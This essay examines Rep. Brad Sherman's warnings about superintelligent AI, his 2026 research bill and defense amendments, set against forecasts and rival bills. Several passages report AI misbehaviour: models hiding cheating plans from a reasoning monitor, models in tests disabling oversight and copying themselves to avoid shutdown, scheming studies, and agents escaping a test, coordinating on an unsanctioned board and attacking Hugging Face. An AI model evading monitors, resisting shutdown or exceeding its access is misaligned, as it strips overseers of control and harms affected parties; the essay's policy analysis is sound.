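At the 2019 hearing Sherman had treated the Turing test as the milestone to watch for. In 2023 he announced that AI had "clearly" met it, and pointed out that ChatGPT has "chat" in its name. He then took most of this back, saying that today's computers "cheat" because they can look at what everyone on the internet has said in reply to a similar question. Citing the MIT professors, he compared ChatGPT to a parrot, which may say the right thing without understanding the words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender and others, had made the comparison well known. Sherman concluded that AI would probably not be intelligent, in his sense of the word, for decades, and that a new test was needed.

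The announcement was premature, because the first good evidence that any system passes the standard version of the test came two years later, in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, about half of them students and the rest online workers. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the AI half the time.

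Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The researchers had told it to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and knew little about the world. Without that persona, judges picked it 36 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which is newer than any model Sherman could have tried in April 2023, scored 21 percent without a persona, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent.

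Sherman was right that the test had stopped being useful for his purpose, though the experiment points to a different reason from his. The judges made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was among the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, not intelligence directly. A superintelligent machine might therefore fail the test unless it hid most of what it knew.

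The charge of cheating is less convincing. A language model normally composes new sentences using patterns it learned from a vast amount of text during training, rather than finding a similar question online and copying the reply. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people might build a thinking machine by building a childlike one and teaching it.

By late 2026 the parrot comparison was out of date. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR was fairly unsure of the size of the speed-up and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. But a system that only repeated what researchers had already written could hardly speed up their work this much. This does not settle whether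 the models understand anything the way people do, but a machine would not need that kind of understanding to be dangerous.

### Sherman's dates and current forecasts

Sherman has given or endorsed at least four dates over the years. They do not all refer to quite the same event.

| Occasion | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 hearing, as he later summarized it | A computer that passes the Turing test and exceeds human intelligence | About 2028 |
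| 2005 UCLA address | A self-aware computer far more intelligent than any human | About 2035 |
| 2023 House speech | An AI that is truly intelligent, and perhaps self-aware and ambitious | After 2050 |
| 2026 bill page, citing OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others | AI that surpasses human intelligence | Within a few years |

Sherman's 2023 date stands out because it is at least 15 years later than the one he gave at UCLA. The MIT briefing probably does not explain the change, since he had already told the September 2022 hearing that these problems would not affect anyone until the second half of the century. He gave no reason for the change on either occasion.

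On May 1, 2023, three days after the speech, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind ChatGPT, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Sherman, who had been warning about superintelligent AI for two decades, had described the danger as distant just as prominent researchers were concluding that it was closer than they had thought.

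The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, now expects events to move much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is very close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

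METR's estimate was their biggest reason. They used it to calculate that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, and then projected this forward in several ways. Their simpler projections put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. A fuller model, which also includes AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of February 2027 when they fitted it to the 1.7 figure alone, and a later date when they added an estimate for May 2026.

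These forecasts deserve some caution. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. The group, the AI Futures Project, had already made another big revision the previous December, when its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back its date for the full automation of coding by about three to five years.

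Even so, 2028 now looks like the most accurate of the specific years Sherman gave. If the new forecasts are roughly right, 2035 is several years too late and "after 2050" is more than two decades too late. The "few years" on the 2026 page fits the forecasts well, but Sherman relied on Altman and others for that estimate. The new forecasts are all about what AI will be able to do. The AI Futures Project gives no date for self-awareness, which Sherman had predicted for about 2035, and its estimates do not settle whether a machine that outperforms every expert would also have ambitions of its own.

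## The 2026 bill, defense bill amendments and UCLA address

By 2026 Sherman had turned his call for safety research into a bill, the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, which would authorize federal research grants and set up a program at NIST. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals the systems set for themselves, and to prevent all of these. Sherman's office says the bill addresses the possibility that AI will stop being a tool and become a "creature" with its own objectives. The bill does not deal with people misusing AI.

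Sherman said on June 14, 2026 that he had recently introduced the bill. His office describes the bill's aims but gives no bill number, introduction date, cosponsors, committee or text. The only sum the office mentions is "a few million", and it is unclear whether the bill authorizes a specific amount or defines its main terms.

NIST is a sensible place for the program because there is no agreed way to measure most of the things on Sherman's list. In 2022 one of its officials told him she knew of no such research there. The agency now also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put that center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Sherman got machine intelligence into the 2003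 nanotechnology law by amending a bill that was already advancing through Congress, and Obernolte's bill might have given him a similar chance.

Sherman's office says it consulted Nate Soares, who worked on the shutdown problem in 2015 and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the office uses the title to sum up the risk. The bill is much milder than the book's proposal, an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, a few million dollars of research won't make superintelligence safe in time, though it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop its development.

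### The small box on top of the big box

Sherman explained the bill to UCLA's graduates on June 14, although someone had advised him not to mention AI. He called the bill the most important legislation he would ever introduce. It would pay for research on what he called "the small box on top of the big box". The big box is the AI, and the small box would monitor it to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction.

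Engineers had already built something like the monitoring half. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to check a stronger model's written reasoning on coding tasks. The weaker model was good at detecting plans to cheat. But when the researchers used its findings to penalize such plans during training, the stronger model often kept cheating without writing its plans down.

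This is a serious problem for Sherman's design because he wants the same box to monitor and to prevent. Training an AI against its monitor may make it better at hiding from that monitor. The two jobs may need separate tools, including at least one monitor that developers never use in training. Monitoring also gets harder as the gap between the boxes grows, and Sherman is most worried about a big box smarter than any human.

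He told the graduates that humanity might "luck out" even without such controls. He said the most powerful computers yet built "don't seem to care if you unplug them" and compared them to a Zen Buddhist mind that is indifferent to whether it continues to exist. But *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes a Future of Life Institute official who said that some advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

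These models may still not have cared, since a system can resist shutdown merely because it has a task to finish, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But if so, not caring offers little protection. Sherman's staff seem to have understood this, because an amendment they drafted four days after the speech lists "shutdown avoidance" among the warning signs.

Sherman still spent a good part of the speech on genetic engineering. His imaginary mammal now weighed a thousand pounds and had a 90-pound brain. He said that whatever genetic engineers produce will be a creature, whereas AI may remain a tool.

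Near the end he asked the graduates to stop thinking about how to beat China and ask instead how to "work with all nations" so that the power of intelligence "remains a human monopoly". He again offered the nuclear nonproliferation treaty as a possible model. The bill could help indirectly, because two rivals can't enforce a limit on dangerous AI without a test they both trust, and NIST's program might develop one.

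However, a human monopoly on intelligence is a stricter goal than the bill's. It would rule out all superintelligence, even if obedient and unambitious, while the bill would let companies keep making AI more intelligent as long as it stayed a tool. Sherman did not tell the graduates which goal he wanted.

### Two amendments to the defense bill

On June 18 Sherman's office drafted two amendments to Rules Committee Print 119-33, which was almost certainly the annual defense authorization bill. The amendments don't name the bill, but the print ran to more than a thousand pages, and one amendment belongs in title XV, which has dealt with cyberspace in recent defense bills.

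That amendment, Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is one sentence long. It would have expressed the sense of Congress that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control whether AI systems can develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication or goals of their own. A sense of Congress has no legal force, so the amendment would not have required or funded anything.

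It fills a gap in the argument for the bill. Sherman's office says that Silicon Valley billionaires have no interest in paying for this research and that the government must do it. But AI companies have the most advanced models, some of which they never release, and government researchers would need the companies' help to study those models.

The other amendment, to which Sherman (2026) gave the same title, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have widened a definition on page 1082. It gives the page and line but not the term. The definition ends in a closing quotation mark, which suggests that the bill was inserting it into an existing law. Under the amendment, the term would also cover an "artificial intelligence process" that may possess any of the following:

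- the capability to threaten the continuity of government or the chain of command, or to cause a widespread loss of human control over advanced AI, critical infrastructure or essential government functions;
- signs of self-awareness, including the capacity to keep and use an internal model of itself over time, or "self referencing consciousness";
- signs of ambition, including misalignment, AI that improves itself, hacking, and deception in pursuit of goals nobody can control;
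- signs of "instrumental goal presentation", self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance.

"Presentation" is probably a mistake for "preservation", since Bostrom expected a capable system to keep its goals unchanged. The last item is a change in Sherman's thinking, or at least in his drafting. For two decades he had described the will to survive mainly as something evolution gave to living things. The amendment includes the possibility that a machine might protect itself as a means to some other end. Soares has long argued this, though Sherman's office credits him only with advice on the bill.

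The definition is also very broad, because a system that "may" have just one of these signs would qualify. A drone that keeps track of its own position and fuel arguably has an internal model of itself. Military cyber units use software to hack, and a program that did so on orders could count as ambitious under this wording. How much that matters depends on the missing term. A broad definition does little harm if it triggers a study or a test, but the Pentagon would have good reason to object if it triggers a ban or a long approval process.

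It is unclear whether either amendment reached a vote. The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider, and it turns many away.

### Can anyone measure self-awareness or ambition?

Researchers can measure some kinds of self-awareness. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model he tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This ability is unreliable, but the model was not just repeating human talk about having a mind, because its answer depended on its internal activity.

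There is no such test for consciousness. The amendment's phrase "indicator properties" probably comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 properties from scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. The list only helps if one of those theories is right, and scientists disagree about which one is.

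NIST would do better to measure what a system knows about itself and its situation than whether it is conscious. Even by that measure, preventing self-awareness altogether may be a mistake, because a chatbot has to know that it is an AI to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. This knowledge becomes more worrying when a system can use it to tell that it is being tested or to work out how its developers might stop it.

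Tests of ambition in AI models have to separate ability from inclination. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether models had the skills to copy themselves and spread. It concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could already manage many of the steps. The results are little help in predicting whether a model would try, which depends on the task and the circumstances. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it.

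A monitoring program would therefore be better at detecting dangerous behavior than at certifying that a system is safe. Researchers learn something important if a model tries to get around a shutdown, but if it doesn't, they may just not have found the situation in which it would.

Other lawmakers have chosen terms that are easier to test. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in 2025, calls for a report on behaviors such as self-replication and scheming, according to the text on congress.wiki. Sherman's bill also includes self-replication, and a NIST scientist would probably know how to begin testing for it. The scientist would have to define "ambition" before testing for that.

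### Is almost nobody working on this?

Sherman's office says that "virtually nothing" is now being done about truly catastrophic risks, and that AI companies do little safety research and focus it on moderate harms such as loss of privacy. As evidence of the danger, the office cites a recent Nature article about AI models that deceive, cheat and plot murder. It doesn't give the title, but the article is almost certainly Matthew Hutson's *AI models that lie, cheat and plot murder* (2025).

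Hutson's article, a news feature, undercuts the office's claim. Sherman's office knows about this behavior only because AI companies and outside groups were already looking for it in safety tests. They include Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deception by AI. The murder was part of a fictional scenario.

Some companies have also tried to prevent it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against deceiving people. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. This is close to the research Sherman wants. However, some of the improvement came from the model becoming more likely to recognize tests, and a few serious failures remained.

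In 2026 federal evaluators were testing some models before release, under agreements with the companies, and outside groups were investigating failures. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The behavior is alarming, but it does not look like a survival instinct.

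So "virtually nothing" is wrong about the kind of research companies do, but much closer to the truth about the amount. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. The count is rough and may leave out many people. But even if each technical researcher cost $1 million a year, the total would be $600 million, or 0.06 percent of $1 trillion. In 2023, Sherman asked for 10 percent of AI research money.

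Other funders have already offered more than Sherman's office is now asking for. In July 2025 the British government and its partners announced £15 million, about $20 million, for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Two years earlier the National Science Foundation and the private funder Open Philanthropy announced a $20 million program on the safety of AI systems that learn. The "few million" his office wants would pay for some useful work on measurement but would not change the balance Sherman complains about.

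His point about incentives is stronger. Companies can choose which risks to study and which results to publish, and a company that finds a serious problem in its own product may lose money by reporting it. Public grants could pay people without that conflict, provided they can get access to the models.

### Other bills and the next Congress

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Three bills from the second half of 2026 address the same danger as Sherman's and go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Los Angeles Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A bill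 from George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have NIST's AI center track how far AI can carry out AI research by itself. Federal evaluators could also request companies' internal figures, including estimates of work done without human review, according to the sponsors in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

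As his office describes it, Sherman's bill requires the least of AI companies. It would still support the other three proposals, because an official with the power to order a shutdown has to know when to use it, and the order would achieve little if the system could evade it. The Sanders and Casar ban depends less on Sherman's research, because it is based on what a system can do and would apply even to one with no ambition. It is also the closest of the four to the human monopoly that Sherman described at UCLA.

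None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Sherman will be back in Congress and can reintroduce his. He finished about a percentage point behind the Republican Larry Thompson in the June primary, according to JNS's *Sherman advances in California primary, defeats J Street-backed challenger*, and both advanced to the general election. Miller's *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation* (2026) names the four Republicans who won House seats in California in November. Thompson is not among them, so Sherman won. Democrats will control both chambers, according to Jewish Dems and Soifer's *A Midterm Hanukkah Metaphor* (2026), which should give a Democrat's research bill a better chance of a hearing. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to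 override a veto.
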